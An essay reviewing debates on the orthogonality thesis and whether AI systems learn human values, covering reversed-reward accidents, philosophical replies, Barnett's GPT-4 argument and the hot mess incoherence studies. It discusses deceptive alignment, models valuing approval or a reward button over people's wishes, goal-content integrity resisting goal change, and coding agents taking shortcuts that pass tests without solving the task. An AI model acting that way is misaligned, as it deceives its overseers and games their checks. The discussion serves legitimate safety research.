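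Two cases give the thesis modest support, since in both a reversed objective left a system's skill intact. The first was an accident in the same OpenAI project as the summaries. The researchers were training GPT-2 to continue a passage of text in a positive tone when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on the project, explains that this kind of penalty stops a model from straying too far from natural language. With both signs reversed, the model still wrote fluently but was trained towards the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only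 after training had finished.

In this case the training used the labellers' judgements about what was bad to make the model produce it. GPT-2 stayed fluent because it had learned to write before this training began and the penalty protected its writing from the new reward. So the case shows that designers can reverse a system's goal, deliberately or through a bug, and keep its skill if the training treats the two separately. It doesn't show that a system could have acquired the skill in the first place while pursuing the reversed goal.

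In the second case, Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they deliberately reversed a drug-design model's usual preference for avoiding toxic molecules, it proposed many that it rated as highly toxic. The designs were untested predictions, so the report is evidence that reversing an objective can redirect a model's search, but not that the designs would have worked.

Both systems were narrow, and neither had an understanding of its designers that it could have ignored. The philosophical objections concern machines that would.

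### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for one kind of intelligence but deny that it supports the usual fears. They set out the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
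3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon think the first two steps use "intelligence" in different senses. In step 1 it means general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more. In step 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The conclusion follows only if both steps use the same sense, and in that case, they argue, one of the steps is false.

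If both steps are about general intelligence, step 2 looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, sometimes for ethical reasons. A machine better than people at practically everything should be able to do this too.

Suppose that both steps are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program has plenty of it, but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, and they ask why a machine that can do this would not also examine its own goal. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual stories, a superintelligent Go program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, but never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go.

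To fill a galaxy with smileys, the smiley-face machine would have to consider energy, materials, competitors and the people who might object, so it would need a very wide frame. Müller and Cannon have good reason to think that such a machine could also consider whether smileys were worth making.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied directly in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but doubts that the machine would change it. To decide whether another goal would be better, the machine needs a standard, and its only standard is its present goal. In the example above, the machine with the faulty classifier can expect 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> smiles, as it counts them, if it keeps its goal. If it switched to counting happy people, it would choose plan A and get only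 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>, so it doesn't switch. Bostrom had already described this reason for an agent to protect its final goals and named it goal-content integrity.

The exceptions follow the same logic. Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI captured by a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the weaker one adopts its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker rewrites its own goal because that will produce the most paperclips.

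Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon blur the distinction between considering a thought and judging it true when they say that some thoughts aren't accessible to the Go program. He argues that the program can consider any thought a human can but won't necessarily accept it, since greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that it is better to keep a promise, other things being equal, is false, and the program is right to reject it.

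Häggström acknowledges that this depends on "better" having no meaning apart from an agent's own goals. His opponents would be right only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and he is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

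On the narrower question of the smiley-face machine, Häggström has the stronger argument. Humans revise their goals, which shows that a general intelligence can do so, but not that every one must. Humans also have many conflicting goals and often don't know what they want, so reflection gives them something to sort out. A machine with a single clear goal might reflect for a long time and find nothing to change. Müller and Cannon also accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that such a machine would be a superintelligence.

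### Whether working out a goal leads to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues against the idea that a machine could have a single clear goal in the first place. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, whether clips count if they are only 20 nanometres long and couldn't hold ordinary paper, or whether a clip still counts when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

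Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal by fitting its goals and beliefs together into a consistent whole, treating none of them as untouchable, much as people do when they work out what they want from life. This responds to the objection that such learning is impossible. According to the objection, if the machine changes its goal for a reason, the reason must appeal to some deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

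He then argues that coherence would lead the machine towards ethics:

1. An agent with coherent plans has to cooperate with its future selves. Parfit's man shows what happens otherwise. The philosopher Sharon Street points out that someone like him would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. They would then have to hire thugs to drag them there, because when Tuesday came they would want to cancel.
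2. Software can copy itself and split, so there is no sharp line between a program's future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
3. The same chain of goals runs back to the machine's designers. To work out its own goal, the machine has to consider what they wanted, so it will make useful paperclips and leave people alive to use them.
4. The designers got their goals partly from other people, again without any sharp line. The machine ends up looking for a goal that fits together with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

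Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If designers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing left to work out, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

If Petersen is right, a machine told to produce smiles would ask why anybody wanted them and realise that molecular smileys missed the point. But step 3 is doubtful. A machine has a practical reason to cooperate with its future selves, because they will carry out its plans, but no such reason to respect its designers' past wishes. It would consult those wishes only if it was unsure of its goal and treated them as a guide to it.

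A learned classifier may never leave the machine unsure in this way. It gives an answer for every picture, including kinds nobody thought of, and that answer may be wrong but still definite. Petersen's exception covers goals simple enough for people to write down, but a classifier can be extremely complicated and still leave no gaps for the machine to fill. Hibbard's frozen recogniser is a goal of this kind.

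Petersen suggests that a machine rewarded through many separate channels would find it harder to cheat and would have to balance one reward against another, which is a form of coherence. Hibbard's plan did this to some extent, using faces, voices and body language. But a machine could balance its rewards perfectly even if they were the wrong rewards. Petersen himself mentions the objection that a thoroughly consistent Caligula might want to maximise suffering.

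In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues against the broader claim that a superintelligence would have to be good. He doesn't discuss the coherence argument, but he denies that moral understanding leads to moral motivation, which any argument of this kind needs. He accepts that a superintelligent machine might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best papers on ethics, but thinks it still might not care about doing what it ought to do.

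Some philosophers would say that moral judgment can't be separated from motivation. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are correct and the truths are knowable, a superintelligence would apparently have to be moral.

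Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a machine declared that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung remarks isn't comforting.

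This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to derive safety from a definition. It is less decisive against Petersen, who claims that a machine still working out its goal would use other people's goals to do so, not that moral knowledge alone would motivate it. The frozen classifier is a better answer to him, because a machine that has one isn't working out its goal.

### What a possible combination leaves open

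Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In a footnote, he says it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked. It doesn't imply that foolish goals are common either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes readers for moving from "a hostile AI is possible" to "intelligence and goals have nothing to do with each other". The second claim makes disaster look almost certain, because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals would be safe for humans.

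The post argues that showing that something is possible has almost no bearing on how likely it is. It gives several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might usually go together. The most practical is that nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and they may find it about as easy to build as any other kind. Another is that a machine might need to acquire some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well.

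Showing that the smiley-face machine is possible is enough to answer critics who call it self-contradictory, but not those who say that nobody is likely to build one.

The expected-utility example also assumes that a machine's knowledge and goals are separate, because the formula has one symbol for each. They are separate in Hibbard's design, which has a frozen recogniser. Dung finds some support for the assumption in reinforcement learning, where designers can train a system to become very good at earning more or less any reward they choose. But he leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward.

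The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that an AI that got human goals wrong couldn't be a competent engineer. He suggests that sensitivity to the moral features of a situation may develop together with sensitivity to its other features, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung answers that understanding morality is different from being moved by it. He concedes, though, that if highly intelligent systems very probably had good goals, the argument for existential risk would be seriously weakened even if the orthogonality thesis were true. The assumption that understanding a goal and pursuing it are separate is especially hard to defend for language models, because developers train what a model knows and how it behaves into the same network, with no separate place for a utility function.

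## The case that trained models learn values and abilities together

A language model learns what people mean by happiness, cruelty and murder from the same text it uses to learn chemistry. Developers then tell it what to do in ordinary English. Some researchers conclude that machine learning has made the smiley-face example outdated. They argue that a model capable of advanced engineering would already have a good idea of what people value, and that its developers could use that idea to set its goal. They can still accept the orthogonality thesis, because their claim is about the systems people actually build.

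### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network to give the correct words a higher probability.

A model can learn moral concepts from this text without anyone labelling its moral content. A novel in which a man secretly reads his daughter's diary is easier to predict with some concept of privacy, and a court judgment is easier to predict with some concept of a promise. The recogniser in *Magical Categories* had only a few labelled pictures to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes many descriptions of joyful, polite and embarrassed smiles, and plenty of discussion of why a painted smile doesn't make anyone happy.

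A pretrained model will continue a cruel speech as readily as a kind one, so a second stage of training has to select the behaviour that developers want. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from it. Developers often add the KL penalty that appeared in the GPT-2 experiments, which keeps the new model close to the pretrained one. In the ideal case, the result has a simple form:

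*π*(answer) ∝ *π*<sub>0</sub>(answer) × e<sup>*r*(answer)/*β*</sup>

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the pretrained model gives an answer, *π* is the probability after further training, *r* is the reward model's score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model responds to some request helpfully 10% of the time, evasively 60% of the time and harmfully 30% of the time, and the reward model scores these responses 2, 0 and −2. With *β* at 1, the new model is helpful 54% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. With *β* at 0.5, it is helpful 90% of the time and harmful about 0.1% of the time.

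The second stage therefore changes how often the model does things it could already do. Behaviour that hardly anyone writes about starts at a great disadvantage. If the pretrained model gave an answer once in a trillion times, that answer would have to score about 28*β* more than ordinary answers to become equally common. But a smaller *β* reduces this disadvantage, and real training only approximates the formula. Training can also favour bad answers if the scores are wrong, as happened when OpenAI's labellers rewarded copied summaries.

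Developers can use ordinary language in training. In a method Anthropic calls constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved versions. Bensinger doubted that programmers could simply tell a seed AI to adopt a better goal, but a language model has at least learnt how people use words like "better".

### Learnt faces and learnt values

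In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compared learning values with learning faces to answer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that a machine with nearly all our values, but without our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found almost none that were obviously misshapen. Leaving out boredom, she argued, is a mistake an adult makes when writing out human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. She guesses that writing out values this way was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote about fragility in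 2009.

Grace used *d* for the distance between the values a machine learns and those its trainers intended. People's values differ too, so *d* doesn't have to be zero for the outcome to be acceptable. If people also learn their values partly from examples, the differences among them come from a similar process and may be about as large as *d*. More data would also make *d* smaller. Grace couldn't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and she doubted that a slightly different concept of justice would be enough.

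Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that the comparison used the wrong sort of face. Some face generators train alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish their pictures from photographs. The generator produces typical faces, but testing whether the discriminator has learnt what a face is would mean searching all possible images for the one it scores highest. One participant in the discussion predicted that this image would look very strange, but hadn't tried the search. A powerful machine with learnt values as its utility function would search in the same way, and might find the outcomes that the function scores most excessively.

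Another participant defended Grace by pointing out that she had claimed only that learnt models don't leave out important features, not that they would survive a determined search for their errors. A safe AI might not need values that robust.

I think Grace and Soares are describing different machines, and the formula above covers both. When *β* is large, the model behaves like the generator, staying close to what people typically write. As *β* approaches zero, it searches for whatever scores highest. Grace's comparison is therefore reassuring about a model that imitates decent conduct, but much less so about one that searches hard for the best score.

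*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between theirs. It points out that image models still classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and that specially altered images can fool them but not people. Even so, the models are reliable enough for practical use, including on pictures unlike those in their training. An AI with strange motives might be reliable in a similar way. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in machines smarter than people, and shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the idea of having to try it.

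Grace makes one large exception to her argument, for what Narayanan and Kapoor call deceptive alignment. If a system only pretended to have the intended values, its actual values could be almost anything, and *d* would no longer be small. Face generators provide no evidence about this danger, because they have no reason to pretend.

### Learning values early

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect a model to learn human values before it acquires dangerous abilities. They argue that these values can't be very complicated, because nearly everyone in a society learns them in childhood, and that moral judgements appear throughout the text that models learn from. The order is the opposite in Bensinger's story of the seed AI, whose designers have to write its goal before it understands people.

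In reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that an AI will find it easy to predict what people want. The AI may also care about things that match those wants during training, but they could stop matching once its situation and abilities change. The analogy is with birth control. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to want sex, among other things. They understood where babies come from when they invented contraception, but they had never wanted to leave as many descendants as possible.

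Pope's short answer to worries of this kind, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is that developers shouldn't reward AIs for bad actions. That is sensible advice, but rewarding only good actions doesn't settle why a model performs them. The AI researcher Sam Marks gave an example in a comment on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Suppose a model knows that its supervisors have a thumbs-up button, which they press during training exactly when they are happy. The model might come to value either their happiness or the button. Both are simple ideas for a model that knows a lot about the world, and Marks doesn't think it's obvious which it would come to value.

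This is close to the original smiley-face problem, except that the model now has an excellent concept of happiness. Early learning ensures that the right concept is available when training shapes the model's motives, but training could still base those motives on a different concept.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

The sharpest dispute began when Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that researchers at MIRI should now think AI safety somewhat easier than they used to. His evidence was GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that year. His argument has four steps:

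1. MIRI's researchers thought that two things would be hard. One was to specify a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The other was to get an AI to care about maximising that function.
2. A machine's private understanding of human values wouldn't provide such a function, because the machine might lie about what it knew or stay silent.
3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions where people can read them, and it generally does what users mean instead of what they literally say. A later version that could also judge images and other material could serve as the function.
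4. So specifying the function is easier than MIRI's researchers expected, whatever turns out to be true about getting an AI to care.

Barnett stresses that he is not accusing MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human value, or that the problem of specifying values is completely solved.

Barnett has good textual evidence for step 1. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* also warned that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. Barnett quotes Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from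 a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which answers people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into a machine's preferences, and that complex human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use those bearings if anyone could build it, but improving the bearings is no reason to expect that anyone will. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

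Soares argues, in remarks that Barnett quotes, that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, not choosing the goal. He recalled people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but that the hard bit was "making it care".

One reader took Barnett to be saying that specifying human values once seemed to require an impossibly long message, but now a line of code could tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. Bensinger objected that a line of code could also tell the machine to phone a random person and ask them, and that nobody thinks this would make the machine safe.

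The telephone comparison is unfair in one respect. A person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could use the same knowledge to make a plan and to judge it. But Bensinger is right that something still has to make the machine obey the answer. If the machine searches for the plan that GPT rates highest, it may also find plans that GPT overrates, which is Soares's objection about faces.

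Another reply in the discussion gives a reason why better knowledge may help less than it seems to. As a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify in terms of what it knows. "What people want" becomes simpler, but so do "what gets high ratings" and "whatever my supervisors will believe". Better knowledge helps only if the intended goal becomes simpler relative to its rivals, and GPT-4's good answers don't show whether it does.

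I think Barnett wins the narrower argument. People once had good reason to doubt that we could get a usable description of ordinary human judgement from a machine before it became dangerous, but now we can. His critics conceded part of this when Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it matched people at science in general, and that this changed some of their views. How much safer this makes us depends on the part of the problem that Barnett set aside.

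### What the smiley-face example was meant to show

The argument about GPT-4 reopened the question of whether Yudkowsky claimed that an AI would fail to learn what people value, or that it would know what they value but not be motivated by it.

Some of Yudkowsky's own words support the view that learning was the problem. *Magical Categories* states that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and that no training data in an AI's "childhood" could fully mark out a category like "good". Yudkowsky also mocks the idea of training a neural network to play chess from won and lost games, an approach that later worked rather well. Hibbard had already complained in 2006 that Yudkowsky hadn't shown a general problem with machines that learn from rewards.

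Other passages support Yudkowsky's current account. In the comments under the same essay, he wrote that an unfriendly AI would model human moral reasoning very accurately, because it would want to predict and manipulate people. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay in which someone wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building and the wish is granted by throwing her out of it. He wrote in the note that the essay is not about what an AI could predict or understand, and that its example isn't literally about an AI.

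The two sides partly mean different things by "learn human values". Yudkowsky consistently expected a superintelligent machine to learn them by itself as part of its world model. His doubts were about which concept Hibbard's simpler recogniser would learn before designers fixed it in the machine's goal.

The smiley-face example was about a machine's motives, but those motives would be wrong partly because the machine would acquire a good concept of happiness too late for its designers to use. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Language models have made this claim about timing look mistaken, but a machine with a good concept of happiness could still be pursuing something else.

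People still disagree about how good a model's concept of human values has to be. One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that current models grasp ordinary human ideas but not what people would want after long reflection, which even a very intelligent person couldn't fully work out. Barnett considers this standard unreasonable. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* refers to judgements that an ordinary person would make, and Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he would settle for an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone. Barnett's lower standard is enough for the smiley-face case, because rejecting a galaxy of molecular smileys doesn't require a finished theory of human values.

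### From saying to doing

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who thinks *Magical Categories* was wrong about learning, asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and it answered as a sensible person would. Paul Crowley, defending Yudkowsky, replied that an AI aiming for high ratings would have given the same answer. Turner's side doubts that training produces systems with that goal, but one sensible answer can't show whether it does.

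Barnett also points out that models usually carry out instructions as their users intended, so his argument doesn't rest only on what models say. But good behaviour can have more than one explanation too. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary way. Later it discovers that it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It never has to lie, because for a long time behaving well serves its goal.

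Barnett answers that present models show no sign of following a long-term plan to gain power. How much that should reassure us depends on how often a model with bad motives would behave well anyway. Suppose someone thinks good and bad motives are equally likely, and expects a model with good motives to behave well in 95% of tests. If a model with bad motives would behave well in 60% of them, one good result raises the probability of good motives to about 61%. If it would also behave well in 95% of them, the result leaves that probability at 50%. Barnett and his critics disagree mainly about how often a model with bad motives would behave well, and whether that rate rises as models become more capable.

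Pessimists face the same difficulty. One participant asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. A model outputs probabilities for the next word, but these don't show what inside the network produces them. The claim that a model "only predicts" needs evidence about its motives as much as the claim that it cares does.

A more useful test would compare a model's answers with its actions in the same case, one where the intended result and the reward conflict. For example, researchers could choose a programming task with a shortcut that passes the automatic checks without solving the user's problem. They would first ask the model what the user wants and whether the shortcut would be acceptable, then give it the task with no sign that anyone will inspect the work.

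| What the model says | What it does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user would accept the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Interpretive error |
| The user would not accept the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Motivational mismatch, if it could have solved the problem |
| The user would not accept the shortcut | Solves the problem | Its stated judgement may guide its actions |

Even the middle result needs a further check, because a model might answer correctly when asked about the user's wishes but fail to use that knowledge during a task. If reminding it mid-task is enough to stop the shortcut, it had probably failed to apply what it knew. If it acknowledges that the user would object and takes the shortcut anyway, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation. Solving the problem is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, since a model that wanted approval would do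 the same.

Another experiment could test Soares's objection about faces. Researchers could have a model rate many possible plans and show people the one it rates highest, then repeat this with ten times as many plans, and so on. If people kept approving of the top-rated plan, that would support Grace's view that learnt values can be close enough. If the top-rated plans became stranger as the number of plans grew, the model's judgement would be good enough for conversation but unsafe as a goal for a powerful machine.

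## The case that AI ability is uneven and its failures inconsistent

The critics judge everything else a machine can do by one absurd mistake. This makes sense only if abilities rise and fall together, so that a machine worse than a child at recognising faces must also be worse than an engineer at engineering. Some philosophers deny that AI abilities work this way. Some AI researchers add that a machine may make different mistakes each time it tries, so one mistake may not even predict its next attempt.

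### No single scale of intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which every intelligent being has a place on one scale. On this model, AI climbs the scale from narrow systems such as chess programs, through human level, to superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a machine scores 95 in chemistry and 20 in reading faces, while a person scores 50 and 90. If chemistry counts three times as much as faces, the machine averages 76 and the person 60. If faces count three times as much, the machine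 averages 39 and the person 80. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that neither weighting is correct, and that for any formula there will be an equally plausible one with a very different result.

They call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill with mistakes few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which surpass people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Pinker's phrase "contraption of gadgets" suggests much the same pattern, although he used it to argue that fears of AI are exaggerated.

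Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example is altered pictures that fool neural networks but not people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the networks respond consistently to real features that people can't see in these pictures. This counts against the conclusion, which critics often draw, that the networks never understood what they were looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the networks reach mostly the same answers as people by a different method, and so fail in different places. A network might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle and still be excellent at recognising most things. People fall for optical illusions too, and we don't take that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

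Success at one task also doesn't guarantee that an AI will succeed at others. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think this shows human-level ability. A high score may go with other abilities in people, but there is no guarantee that it does in a machine. An AI that designed a brilliant molecule might likewise be hopeless at running a factory.

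This weakens the argument that a perceptual error would make the smiley-face machine a poor engineer. The molecular smiley could be like one of the altered pictures, a rare case in which an otherwise excellent recogniser makes a mistake. Even if Hibbard was right that such a failure is unlikely, the failure wouldn't prove that the machine failed at other tasks.

How strongly a blunder counts as evidence of weakness elsewhere depends on how closely a machine's abilities are linked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly support their claim that the links can be weak with research on humans and other animals, not with measurements across many AI systems. If face recognition and mechanical design improved together in AI, a bad mistake about faces would be some evidence of bad engineering, though not proof. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also doesn't apply to a motivational mismatch, which doesn't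 require a gap in ability.

### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, questioned a different assumption, that a very intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Stories about a machine that fills the universe with paperclips depend on this assumption. Humans are clever, yet they change their minds, sabotage their own plans and want incompatible things. He proposed that this is the usual pattern, and that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

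To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, which the instructions described as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals and how far it avoids undermining itself. He didn't tell the participants his theory. Within each category, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group generally considered it.

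Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and acknowledged its weaknesses. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted that term differently. People may also find the behavior of intelligent creatures harder to understand, so a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look more erratic.

He also pointed out that a less coherent agent can be more effective. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. For example, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 30, while an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% has an effectiveness of 8.

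This concession bears more on how dangerous an AI would be than the survey does. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. In a later discussion of the theory, one reader remarked that orcas would be much safer next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm were more coherent.

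### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

Error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

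Error-incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means a model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average, leaving no consistent error. If the total error is 0.20, a variance of 0.04 gives an incoherence of 0.2, and a variance of 0.16 gives 0.8.

Two imaginary coding agents show what these numbers could mean. Each repeatedly attempts a job with 100 automatic tests and fails an average of 20 tests per attempt.

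| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 60 | 0 |
| Tests it passes 80% of the time | 25 | 100 |
| Tests it always fails | 15 | 0 |
| Bias<sup>2</sup> | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Incoherence | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Running agent A again would rarely help, because most of its failures come from the same 15 tests. Agent B can pass every test but is unreliable on all of them.

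Hägele and colleagues used this method on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems that models solve by editing code. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probability a model gives each answer. These questions covered science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and the model's own attitudes to safety, such as whether it would accept being switched off. The main models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These were current in the summer of 2025, so newer models may have different levels of incoherence.

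The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were right about equally often. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked an open-ended question about being disconnected.

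Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, which they judged by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, and that trend was noisy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently, which is the opposite of the smiley-face machine, which pursues the wrong goal with perfect competence. But every training example moved towards the lowest point, so the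 networks had no faulty goal to learn.

The researchers also found that averaging several answers reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers would cut a variance of 0.16 to 0.04. This is practical for calculations and designs, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as pouring concrete. Setting a larger reasoning budget (telling a model to think for longer) also reduced incoherence slightly in most models, but incoherence rose by much more when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

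### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong writer RobertM objected that the paper used "incoherence" much more narrowly than people ordinarily do. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, yet it hardly ever makes a mistake. He asked why such incoherence should reassure anyone who fears that the model will pursue a harmful goal.

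One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Another author defended the substance, replying that if such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would at least vary between copies of the model and over time, which would make it harder for the copies to work together on a galaxy of smileys.

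RobertM also thought the paper had exaggerated the effect of size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell as the models grew in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The second author answered that two of the three main comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence. But one of those two was the 2023 survey of opinions, which is weak support for a claim about language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with size inconsistent and the link with long tasks their most robust finding.

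Even that finding has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more answers to a question look reasonable than a short one can. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model answered them. The comparison within each question doesn't rule this out.

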